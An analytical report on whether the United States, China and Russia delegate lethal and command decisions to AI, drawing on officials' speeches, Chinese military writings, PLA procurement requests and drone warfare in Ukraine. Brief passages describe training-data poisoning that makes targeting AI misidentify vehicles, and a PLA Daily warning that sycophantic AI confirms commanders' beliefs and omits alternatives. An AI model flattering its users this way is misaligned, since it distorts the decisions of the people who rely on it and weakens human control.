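Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was a leading advocate of the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use AI and autonomy to make up for Chinese and Russian gains in precision weapons. At a Washington think tank in December 2015, he offered "a hypothesis" that regimes which consider people the weak link in a military system will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" (Work 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*).

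As evidence for this, Work said that the Soviet Union had planned a completely automated reconnaissance-strike complex, a network joining sensors to precision weapons, and that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. He also quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, who thought it might soon be possible to create a fully robotic unit that could conduct operations independently.

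None of this shows a government deciding to delegate. Gerasimov was describing a possibility. The United States was investing heavily too, and Work expected the Pentagon to spend $12 billion to $15 billion on wargames, experiments and demonstrations for his own strategy. The Soviet plan is more relevant, but it was only a plan. Soviet leaders did not support an automatic mode for Perimeter when officials discussed one in the 1980s.

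Defense One's report on the speech, *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015), mentioned stronger evidence that Work had left out. In March 2014 Russia's Strategic Missile Forces announced that they would guard five missile sites with armed robots able to select and destroy targets with no human in or on the loop. That would go further than the American exemption for supervised base defences. But the announcement doesn't show that the robots were deployed, and robot sentries are weak evidence that Russia would let software direct an army. Work's speech was about conventional war, so his forecast covered weapons and perhaps command, but not nuclear launch.

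Work did not think his forecast about rivals meant that the United States should automate in the same way, because he expected full automation to be a weakness. A month earlier, in a conversation transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, he had warned that automated systems use algorithms based on old data, while a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. He wanted machines to help people make better decisions faster. He hoped that authoritarian rivals would copy this approach, because doing so would require them to give their junior officers more initiative, which might eventually change their societies.

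In March 2016 he gave a more specific reason for the forecast. Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports him as saying that authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act independently because they would keep the power to act among a handful of leaders. At the same event he promised that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine. *Work* (Pellerin, 2016), the Pentagon's account, records that he made an exception to this promise for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare.

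Work was less sure about speed. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021), who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes Work asking while in office how the United States would respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. If bad decisions made quickly can beat good ones made slowly, automation is no longer a weakness, and the forecast that rivals will remove the human becomes a reason for the United States to do the same.

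### Pentagon officials in 2019 and 2020

Work's successors talked less about political culture and more about products. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2019, Secretary of Defense Mark Esper said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. In *Secretary of Defense Remarks for DOD Artificial Intelligence Symposium and Exposition*, ten months later, he said that they were selling "autonomous drones they claim can conduct lethal targeted strikes". He now stated the drones' autonomy as fact and attributed only the strike capability to the manufacturers' claims.

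In both speeches, Esper's only evidence was the manufacturer's marketing. That marketing shows what the company thinks foreign customers want to buy, but not whether the drone works as advertised or whether China's own army would use it without an operator's approval.

Esper also said that Beijing was investing in autonomous submarines. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) added that a submerged vessel would be extremely difficult to control remotely because it receives only low-bandwidth radio signals, a point Esper had not made. This supports the American claim better than the drone brochures do, but it applies equally to American submarines. A submarine could also navigate by itself for weeks and still need permission to fire.

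Esper referred to command most clearly in the 2020 speech, compared with the other early statements. He said that Moscow had announced AI-enabled autonomous systems for ground vehicles, aircraft, nuclear submarines, and command and control. He did not say whether anyone would have to approve the orders these systems produced, and an autonomous function on a nuclear submarine need not involve launching its missiles.

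Nand Mulchandani, then acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, complained in 2020 that China and Russia were exporting autonomous combat systems "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards", as The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?* reports. He treated silence as a sign that the safeguards did not exist. Silence may be a fair reason for caution about secretive governments, but it is not evidence of how much authority a state has delegated. The United States also kept its nuclear pre-delegation secret for decades, including the limits Eisenhower put on it.

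Esper used the claim to argue for money and speed, not for removing American operators. He told the commission that whoever mastered AI first would have a decisive advantage for many years, and that Congress was slowing the Pentagon down with short-term budgets while adversaries kept going. In 2019 he described AI that would sort targets in milliseconds before a person decided whether to fire, and in 2020 he said that AI's role was to support human decision-makers, not replace them.

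The Air Force had earlier commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that investigated how rivals might behave. In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, completed in 2018, Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) asked whether potential adversaries would accept restraints comparable to American ones and, if not, whether American self-restraint might be a disadvantage in a future war. Officials who answered the first question usually assumed an answer to the second, although the two are separate.

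### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Esper had addressed, published its final report in March 2021. The Next Web (2021) describes the commission as headed by Robert Work and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* names Andy Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle among the other members.

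The commission advised the United States not to join a treaty banning autonomous weapons, because commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* summarizes the argument as being that a ban would deny the weapons to the United States and its allies without affecting their adversaries. Work had forecast what authoritarian states would prefer, and the commission extended this to whether they would keep a promise. According to Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons*, the commission also worried that adversaries might interpret existing law differently, and it recommended developing international standards of practice.

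For nuclear weapons, however, the NSCAI wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize their use, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The Cipher Brief reports that the commission considered such pledges impossible to verify but thought they could still be stabilizing. The commission dismissed arms control of AI-enabled weapons, though, calling it technically unverifiable at present.

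The two positions are compatible if the promises differ in how much anyone would gain by breaking them. As the worked example suggested, most governments probably have no reason to automate nuclear launch whatever a rival does, so they give up little by promising not to. The gain from breaking a promise about drones is larger relative to the risk. But then the incentive to break a promise is what makes it unreliable, and a democracy with the same incentive would also be tempted to break it.

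Critics thought the commission was using distrust to justify what it already wanted. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the commission had answered the moral problem of autonomous weapons by recommending that the United States race ahead and do so "ethically". The commission doubted that a treaty would restrain anyone except its own side, but it also warned that unchecked global use of such weapons could increase the risk of unintended escalation, as quoted in The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*.

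### Whether distrustful leaders prefer machines

The argument from distrust has some force. A ruler who fears that his officers will hesitate, defect or turn their weapons on him already has reason to limit their initiative, and he may prefer equipment that carries out orders automatically.

But the same ruler has reasons to distrust military AI. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) warns in an April 2026 policy paper that modern AI is hard to inspect and open to sabotage. An enemy who corrupts the training data can make a system mistake one kind of vehicle for another, and neither the operator nor the system would detect the error. A leader who replaces colonels with software also has to trust the people who train and update it, and one disloyal engineer might be able to reach every drone in the army, rather than the single regiment a colonel commands.

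A distrustful leader can also take discretion away from subordinates without giving it to a machine. The Soviet preliminary command restricted what officers could do while keeping the decision at the top, and this kind of centralization fits what is known of Soviet practice better than Work's hypothesis does. Distrust of subordinates seems to be a good reason to centralize decisions, but delegating them to a machine is only one way to do that, and it is risky.

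Central control depends on communications. If an enemy jams the link to a drone, a leader can no longer approve its attacks from the capital and must leave the decision to a nearby officer or to the software. ARI considers lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy. In that situation, Work may well be right that a dictator would choose the software sooner than a democratic government would. By this reasoning, evidence that a rival is preparing to operate through heavy jamming would support the claim that it will remove the human better than evidence that it is a dictatorship.

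Weaker legal limits are a second reason to expect rivals to delegate decisions to machines. A government with no independent courts or press faces less political backlash when its weapons kill civilians, so it has less reason to fear such accidents. It still suffers when those weapons destroy its own aircraft or start an unwanted war. The argument also assumes that American limits are strict, which is less clear than officials have suggested.

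The third reason, speed, applies to any state, authoritarian or not. Scharre expects competition to push any military towards automation if faster reactions win battles. He compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms automated to keep up with one another and markets became prone to sudden crashes. The American exceptions for missile defence and cyber defence exist because people react too slowly for those tasks, and the exceptions could grow under any system of government.

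### What American policy requires

The contrast with authoritarian rivals depends on the United States keeping a person in charge of each attack. The National Interest's *Would Russia Or China Unleash AI Weapons Without Human Control*, for example, says American guidelines require a human "in the loop" for decisions about lethal force. Scharre told podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that senior American officers often talk this way but it is "not actually official US policy".

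Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment and senior review, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It is a Defense Department policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

American practice has been stricter than the directive. Scharre and Work (2019) noted that nobody had ever used the policy's waiver provision, and saw a strong argument that the United States had already sworn off "killer robots". But this restraint was a matter of habit, so a Chinese planner who read only the directive could reasonably conclude that the United States had kept its options open.

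Formal human control has also failed in weapons the United States has used for decades. ARI describes two accidents with the Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first, an operator had less than ten seconds before a Patriot missile hit a friendly Tornado jet. The Army then put its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, apparently without realizing or remembering that this would make the system fire automatically, and it shot down another friendly aircraft.

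### "Wartime speed" and a minimum of five seconds

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, published a new AI strategy in January 2026. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called for adoption at "wartime speed". ARI also credits him with the phrase "accelerate like hell", but the article it cites dates from November 2023, when Biden was president. If an earlier official said it, the phrase supports ARI's broader point that two administrations have treated adoption as a race in which delay is worse than unsolved safety problems.

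The department's contract dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, became public in early 2026. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which American forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. In ARI's account, Anthropic wanted to preserve certain safety guardrails and the department wanted to preserve its full capabilities. Anthropic sued the administration in March. The department's position is consistent with a belief that a rival accepts no such limits, but ARI does not report that officials gave this reason. A military may also resist a supplier's restrictions because it doesn't want a company deciding how it fights. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that beliefs about China are driving American policy.

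It did give China an opportunity to reverse the accusation. On 11 March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a question about reports that Washington had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports him saying that all weapons that use AI must remain under human control. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* quotes him warning of a future like *The Terminator*, the film Work had used to describe America's rivals.

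ARI wants Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement before the department buys many more of these systems. Its main proposal would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, with notice to Congress, and it would not apply to defensive systems that cannot wait. Before winning a contract, suppliers would also have to document how they tested a system, what data they trained it on and how it is known to fail.

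ARI chose a minimum of five seconds because people apparently cannot form a basic understanding of a situation in less than about three, and gain little after about seven. Part of its evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose results may not apply well to a soldier looking at a blurred image of a truck. ARI also argues that operators with ten seconds or less cannot really override a machine, as in the Patriot accident, which implies that its own minimum is too short. An operator taking five seconds per attack could approve 720 an hour, and ARI concedes that the minimum is only a precondition for judgment.

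The proposal partly answers Work's question about speed. ARI quotes an earlier argument by Scharre that keeping a person in the loop need not cause much delay in many cases, because the person only authorizes the target and the missile already guides itself. ARI also argues that relying on autonomy creates a weakness, because adversaries will study autonomous weapons and learn to deceive them. If so, a rival that removes its operators gives the United States a weakness to exploit. Work held a similar view in 2015, although he later helped lead a commission that rejected a ban on such weapons.

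### Whether this is an arms race

Officials and scholars also disagree about whether to call this competition an arms race. A group of AI and robotics researchers warned in a 2015 open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, said in 2018 that there might be an arms race but the United States wasn't yet in it. By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisition for the Air Force, was warning of a "digital arms race with China". Esper had already told the NSCAI that "we're in a race".

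Scharre's 2021 article rejects the term "arms race" for military AI. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at more than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25. Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable rivals who react to each other. But an outside estimate put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

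The figure is only indirect evidence, because it is a share of one country's budget in one year rather than a growth rate, but it shows that AI was far from driving an arms race in Wallace's sense. To raise a $700 billion budget by 10 percent through AI alone, the Pentagon would have had to increase its AI spending from $5 billion to $75 billion in a single year.

The test probably suits battleships better than software. A military that already owns thousands of drones could make them more autonomous with a software update at little cost, and its rival could respond as cheaply. Low spending is therefore good evidence that the two sides are not in a ruinous spending contest, but weak evidence that they are not reacting to each other. Scharre partly accepts this. He prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, and he thinks states could have an "arms race in speed" in which each automates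 to keep up and none gains. He cites a precedent from the First World War, when fear of French work on poison gas helped push Germany to develop its own, which increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either side much advantage.

In the 2025 interview, Scharre described US-Chinese rivalry as an "adoption competition". He put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget and, like Horowitz, argued that using a technology well matters more than having it first. This conflicts with Esper's view that the first country to harness AI will dominate for years. If Scharre is right, a rival that hurries to automate may gain little, so its haste is a poor reason to hurry too. But he considers Work's question difficult, and he expects pressure for speed to push people out of more decisions over several decades. His disagreement with those who see a race is therefore mainly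 about spending and timing.

The term matters because officials who believe they are in a race may cut testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members in April 2000. If officials shorten tests of military AI because they fear China is ahead, they make it riskier to delegate decisions to AI and harder to tell how large the risk is.

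## What Chinese writings, purchases and statements show

American officials have based their forecast about China mostly on its political system and on advertisements for its drones. More direct evidence comes from what Chinese officers and engineers write about military AI, what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tries to buy, and what Beijing says officially. Most of this evidence suggests that the PLA wants AI to advise commanders and guide weapons, and that many Chinese experts distrust machines that act alone. But some PLA writers expect machines to take over command, and almost no public information shows how much authority any Chinese system has in practice.

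### Defence journals

For *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed 58 Chinese military journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. CSET used journals because official plans are a poor guide to what a military is building, and sceptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as insincere. The experts expected AI to make it easier to find, track and strike targets, mainly through smarter munitions, drones and surveillance software. They also feared that an enemy could fool AI systems with specially designed inputs or attack command and control through software flaws. They believed AI would undermine strategic stability, most often because it could cause miscalculation or escalation, or weaken a country's ability to retaliate.

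*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines another 59 articles, from 2020 to 2022. Their writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but many thought the PLA was still behind. They complained about data, sensors, testing standards and networks that might fail in a major war. Many also had misgivings about using AI that nobody could fully trust, because it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians, attack friendly forces or fight badly. CSET's summary of the study contrasts these misgivings with some American accounts of Chinese views, such as the NSCAI's final report.

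*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles on AI and future warfare. Bresnick reports that the vast majority of the scholars, most of them in the PLA or the defence industry, worry that a conflict could spiral out of control if operations speed up and machines make decisions. In almost every article that dealt with escalation, the writers argued that AI would make it harder to control. Some warned that unexplained AI behaviour could make NC3 less reliable. Others thought the race for military AI could lead countries to field systems before testing them properly, and Scharre fears the same on the American side.

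These warnings are more believable because calling AI-driven escalation uncontrollable contradicts PLA crisis doctrine, which holds that China can control an escalation and even benefit from it. But Bresnick cautions that none of the articles is authoritative guidance, and he sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its approach. His two samples may also overlap, so they probably don't independently confirm each other.

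The experts' misgivings are mostly about reliability. They expect serious harm from accidents with their own machines, which favours restraint in the earlier model. But an engineer who objects to software because it can't yet tell friend from foe may stop objecting once it can. Some experts may also describe obstacles to get funding.

It can also be hard to tell what a Chinese author thinks. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found no public PLA policy on the ethics of military AI, because the PLA treats its plans for new technology as state secrets. Recommending policy is the Communist Party's job, so a researcher who worries about who would answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes will summarize Western scholars with the same concern. Scientists at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, for example, cited only foreign publications in a 2021 article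 on autonomous weapons and concluded that the best weapon at present combines a human with a machine. An article about the dangers of American drones may therefore be a warning about Chinese ones or just criticism of the United States.

### The PLA's own newspaper

*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Communist Party vets its articles, so they carry more weight than journal papers, though they are not orders. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a colonel in Japan's army, examines all of the roughly 370 military theory articles the newspaper ran in 2023. It counts 132 that referred to "intelligentization", the Chinese term for rebuilding the military around AI. Of these, 40 discussed military decision-making and 27 discussed unmanned weapons.

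In most of the articles on decision-making, AI's role was to help commanders decide faster. But some writers expected something closer to what Robert Work predicted, with AI developing in three phases. It would first improve human decisions, then draft entire operational plans from a commander's guidance, and finally run the process from planning through combat, dominating decisions on the battlefield. The articles cited AI's scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad as evidence that it could surpass most commanders, but those scores are weak evidence of whether it could command troops under fire.

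They also drew on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned without studying human games and beat an earlier program that had learned from them. They reasoned that a military AI might one day fight so well that only another AI could defeat it. This is the Chinese version of the argument that a state must delegate because its rival will. It also appeared before 2023. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) described Chinese writers who imagined a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

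Other writers in the same newspaper disagreed. They warned that unmanned weapons could escape control, that biased data could cause malfunctions, and that operations could move too fast for political leaders to keep up. Some wanted a human in the loop, and others held that humans would remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the dangers well but is betting on AI anyway, because it believes AI will create new forms of war that make today's problems irrelevant. One article compared these problems to the horse manure in London's streets, which stopped being a problem when cars replaced carriages.

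The newspaper had also printed both views in a 2021 column that Metcalf describes. One writer expected unmanned systems to take over nearly all combat, and another insisted that humans must control the "right to fire". The column ended without resolving the disagreement, and Metcalf infers that the PLA, and by extension the party, was undecided.

On 31 December 2024 *PLA Daily* published a firmer statement. It argued that AI lacks self-awareness and cannot take responsibility for its decisions, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. *PLA Daily* said machines should analyse data and suggest actions, but commanders should make the final decision because nobody can fully see how AI reaches its conclusions. It also said that even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for final decisions.

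The same article summed up its preferred arrangement as "humans plan and AI executes". This could mean that software carries out each attack a commander has approved, or that a commander plans a raid but delegates target selection during it to the drones. The article's emphasis on final human decisions suggests the first reading.

Another article, in *PLA Daily*, concerned AI systems that flatter their users. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article called this a "severe threat" because a system trained to please may confirm what a commander already believes and leave out the alternatives. The commander would still make the decision, but based on a distorted assessment. The article also described generative AI as moving rapidly into command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. It is evidence that decision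 support is spreading in the PLA and that someone there is worried about its effect on human control.

### What the PLA tried to buy

The PLA's purchasing documents are a better guide to its intentions than essays on future war, because the PLA was offering money for what they describe. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read a large subset themselves. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes.

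For strategic decisions, the PLA wanted software that would collect news, social media posts and business data, display events on maps, and predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. In one request, it sought help planning responses to "major international and domestic events". For tactical decisions, it wanted systems that would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location and connect reconnaissance with supporting fire. In another request, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne platforms at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

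The targeting requests show fairly clearly that the PLA was mainly interested in machines that could find targets, and much less in machines that could decide to attack them. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned the last.

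However, Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research and found no requests for major weapons systems. These two kinds of request are the most likely to specify when a weapon may fire by itself, so the study can't rule out that the PLA was asking for weapons that do so.

A few requests came closer to delegating decisions to machines. One type called for software that would automatically take defensive action when it found a weakness in a network, similar to the exception Work had made for American cyber operations. The system for controlling 80 aircraft could also make human control difficult if the aircraft were armed, which the study does not specify. If each aircraft attacked one target within the same ten minutes, a single operator would have an average of 7.5 seconds to approve each attack. A military with such a system would be tempted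 to let attacks proceed unless the operator vetoed them.

The study does not mention nuclear weapons, nuclear decision-making or NC3, and it discusses the requests for submarine-detection technology in connection with American naval power and a possible war over Taiwan. This would be almost as likely if China wanted to automate nuclear launch as if it had no interest in doing so, because the PLA aimed these public requests largely at companies outside the traditional defence industry and would hardly ask them to help automate a launch order.

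The documents also don't show which products worked or whether the PLA adopted any of them. Probasco and colleagues didn't count the requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The requests are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check its conclusions.

The forecasting software may matter more in a crisis than the targeting software. If Chinese leaders rely on programs that interpret world events from open sources, a signal that a diplomat would understand might look quite different in a program's summary. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the United States may need new ways of signalling to China, and they want the two governments to discuss the responsible use of decision support.

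### Party control and distrust of officers

The PLA serves the Communist Party directly, which gives the party a strong reason to resist autonomous weapons. Metcalf points out that anyone who uses such a weapon gives up control to software at some point, which current PLA doctrine does not accept. In his view, the party's main difficulty is benefiting from autonomy while keeping the absolute control of the military that it demands. Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that centralization may even limit the PLA's use of advice from machines. Software that recommends an action within seconds is less useful to an officer who must wait for permission from above.

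Distrust of officers could encourage China's leadership to use AI in command. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Nouwens (2025) argues in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* that disloyalty could be another reason. If corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could turn to AI-enabled command to bypass people it can't rely on. PLA researchers imagine an eventual "command brain", trained partly through simulations because the PLA has little recent experience of war. Nouwens describes this as a distant goal, with obstacles that include political risk, bias, unreliability and a shortage of good data and talent.

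These motives are compatible if the party wants to shift authority from middle-ranking commanders to software while keeping the decisions it cares about most. Software could pass down orders, direct units and report on officers who disobeyed. That would resemble Work's 2016 forecast about authoritarian leaders. Officers' incompetence alone, however, is a better reason to give them advice than to replace them. Nouwens finds no reliable way to measure how far the PLA has integrated AI.

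Preparations for heavy jamming would also support the American claim. Between 2020 and 2022, Chinese experts worried about keeping communications working in a high-intensity war. The later purchase requests included algorithms to counter jamming and communication networks within drone swarms. This suggests the PLA is at least trying to preserve the links that human control depends on. It may also want drones that keep attacking when the links fail, but the study leaves out most of the documents that would show this.

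### AI in nuclear command

Chinese experts discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) fairly openly, mostly as a help to human decision-makers. China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the US Department of Defense believes China is building sensors that would allow it to launch on warning, according to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The sensor data could overwhelm commanders in a crisis, so some Chinese scholars want AI to filter it, separate false warnings from real ones and suggest possible responses.

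Others think the risks are too great. One writer argues that there is too little good data to train a reliable system, a worry Horowitz shares about missile warning. An enemy could also corrupt the data, or show some forces and hide others to mislead the software. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology fear that AI-assisted cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems very quickly. A government under such an attack might feel pressure to fire before it knew who was responsible, especially if it had adopted launch on warning.

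Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, concludes that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI for nuclear command and emphasize human intervention. He also writes that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI in NC3 because each assumes the others are, but he gives no example of a Chinese decision based on this assumption. He reports some agreement among Chinese experts that no nuclear-armed state clearly intends to apply AI or autonomous systems to the weapons themselves. They expect AI to have more influence on the surrounding systems, such as early warning and missile defence.

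The Chinese interest in NC3 that these two studies describe does not extend to letting a machine order a launch. But a leader who has a few minutes to choose from a list of options written by software may not have much more control than one who can only veto its choice. It is unclear whether the experts' views resemble the government's. China Brief notes that Beijing reveals little about its nuclear operations, let alone any plans to use AI in them, and that this limits how well anyone can predict its choices from academic debate.

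### Official statements and the definition of an autonomous weapon

Official statements consistently favour human control. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control, quoted by Yuan, calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control. In a statement at the United Nations a month earlier, China asked countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

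Beijing wrote many of these statements for foreign readers and gives up little by making them. Metcalf quotes a description of China's 2021 position paper on military AI as "more aspirational than actionable". China has also declined to join declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI. Yuan reports that analysts see this as an attempt to keep as much flexibility as possible in its competition with the United States.

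How much "human control" rules out depends on which autonomous weapons China considers unacceptable, and it defines these very narrowly. In a 2018 position paper for the United Nations talks, Chinese diplomats listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2022 working paper, they used almost the same list to define the unacceptable ones. The table applies the list to a hypothetical drone that selects and attacks armoured vehicles by itself unless an operator calls it off.

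| Characteristic | Meaning | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive or other means to kill | Yes |
| Absolute autonomy | No human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission | No, because an operator can intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets | No, it attacks only armoured vehicles |
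| Evolution | It learns by itself and gains abilities beyond what humans expect | No, its software is fixed |

The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable. The drone has only one, so China could consider it acceptable, although the American directive would classify it as autonomous. The 2022 paper explicitly allows highly autonomous weapons that comply with the laws of war and that humans can suspend at any time. Few armies would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because they couldn't stop it from attacking their own troops. China could therefore support a ban on unacceptable weapons and give up almost nothing it was likely to build.

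The definition also weakens the official promise of human control, because a veto might be enough to satisfy that promise. Like American policy, China's position keeps the option of autonomous weapons open. Chinese writers do call for restraint at home as well as abroad. The *PLA Daily* writer who wanted humans to control the "right to fire" was addressing Chinese soldiers, and his standard was stricter than the one China's diplomats presented abroad. The newspaper's editors presumably know that foreign analysts read it, yet they have also printed forecasts of command by machine.

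### How Chinese experts see American AI

In the articles from 2016 to 2020, Chinese experts tended to describe US military AI as more advanced than open sources supported. CSET found that they sometimes relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investments and forces, and it compared their concern to the American fear of a missile gap. But CSET could check the Chinese estimates only against public information, and secret American programmes might make those estimates less wrong than they look.

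The experts feared that American AI could overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command and control to attack, or leave China less time to respond to an imminent strike. They worried about systems such as the AGM-158C, an anti-ship missile that uses AI, and software that automatically finds and exploits network flaws. They also worried about American programs for decision support and training, which would leave the formal decision with a person. As in the Cold War cases, the rival's capabilities seem to have caused more alarm than any belief that it would remove people from decisions.

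The fear is greatest for China's nuclear forces. Yuan describes a concern that AI-enabled surveillance could help the United States find launchers on land and at sea and destroy them, even with conventional weapons. A 2021 *PLA Daily* article warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and strike first, leaving only one side able to destroy the other. According to China Brief, some Chinese scholars find this exaggerated because drones with conventional explosives can't do much damage to hardened silos and would struggle to find submarines in a vast ocean or mobile launchers hidden in mountains. But others have already concluded that China must make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

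These fears rest partly on American strategy documents. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025), a study of 140 Chinese articles, opens with a quotation from Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a large defence contractor. Wang wrote that the United States had announced Work's Third Offset Strategy to widen its lead over potential opponents, and that China "urgently needs to catch up". The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, similarly says the PLA feared a "generational gap" with the American military, even though it thought it was close to overtaking the United States in AI.

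At about the same time, Americans were worried about falling behind. CSET cites a 2021 news report in which a former Pentagon software chief said that the United States had already lost the AI contest to China. Both sides could be right about particular technologies, but they could not both be behind overall. The Chinese samples are now several years old, and Yuan believes that China is narrowing the gap rapidly. Chinese experts may therefore have become less impressed by American AI since then.

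The mistake can speed up competition even if neither side delegates any decisions. CSET found that Chinese experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to spend more on AI and intelligent weapons. It advised American leaders to think carefully before building certain systems, such as one that would autonomously track China's mobile missile launchers, and to pursue confidence-building measures with Beijing. But it could not tell whether China would slow its own work in return.

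## Targeting in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Recent wars are better evidence of how far states delegate decisions to machines than journal articles or purchase requests are, because a military that automates decisions in wartime has to accept the risks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Israel, Russia and Ukraine had all built AI into their operations before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In Ukraine, jamming has led both armies to let drones finish attacks without a pilot. In Gaza and Iran, software helped choose thousands of targets. People formally approved them, reportedly with little review in some cases.

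### How jamming rewards autonomy

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are flown by remote pilots, who receive video from the drone and send steering commands by radio. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the same frequencies, which gets stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone approaches. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most. Flying low makes this worse, because hills and buildings block the signal.

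Terminal guidance solves this by letting the drone complete the attack alone. The pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone then tracks the target from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit uses about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7.

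An army has good reason to want such a large gain whether or not the enemy's drones also guide themselves. Enemy jamming pushes armies towards self-guiding drones, much as American missiles pushed the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. An army's beliefs about how much the enemy delegates to machines add little to that pressure.

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target, but the pilot can't call off the attack once the link fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for a civilian car to stop beside the target.

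Having software find the target as well is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, 2026).

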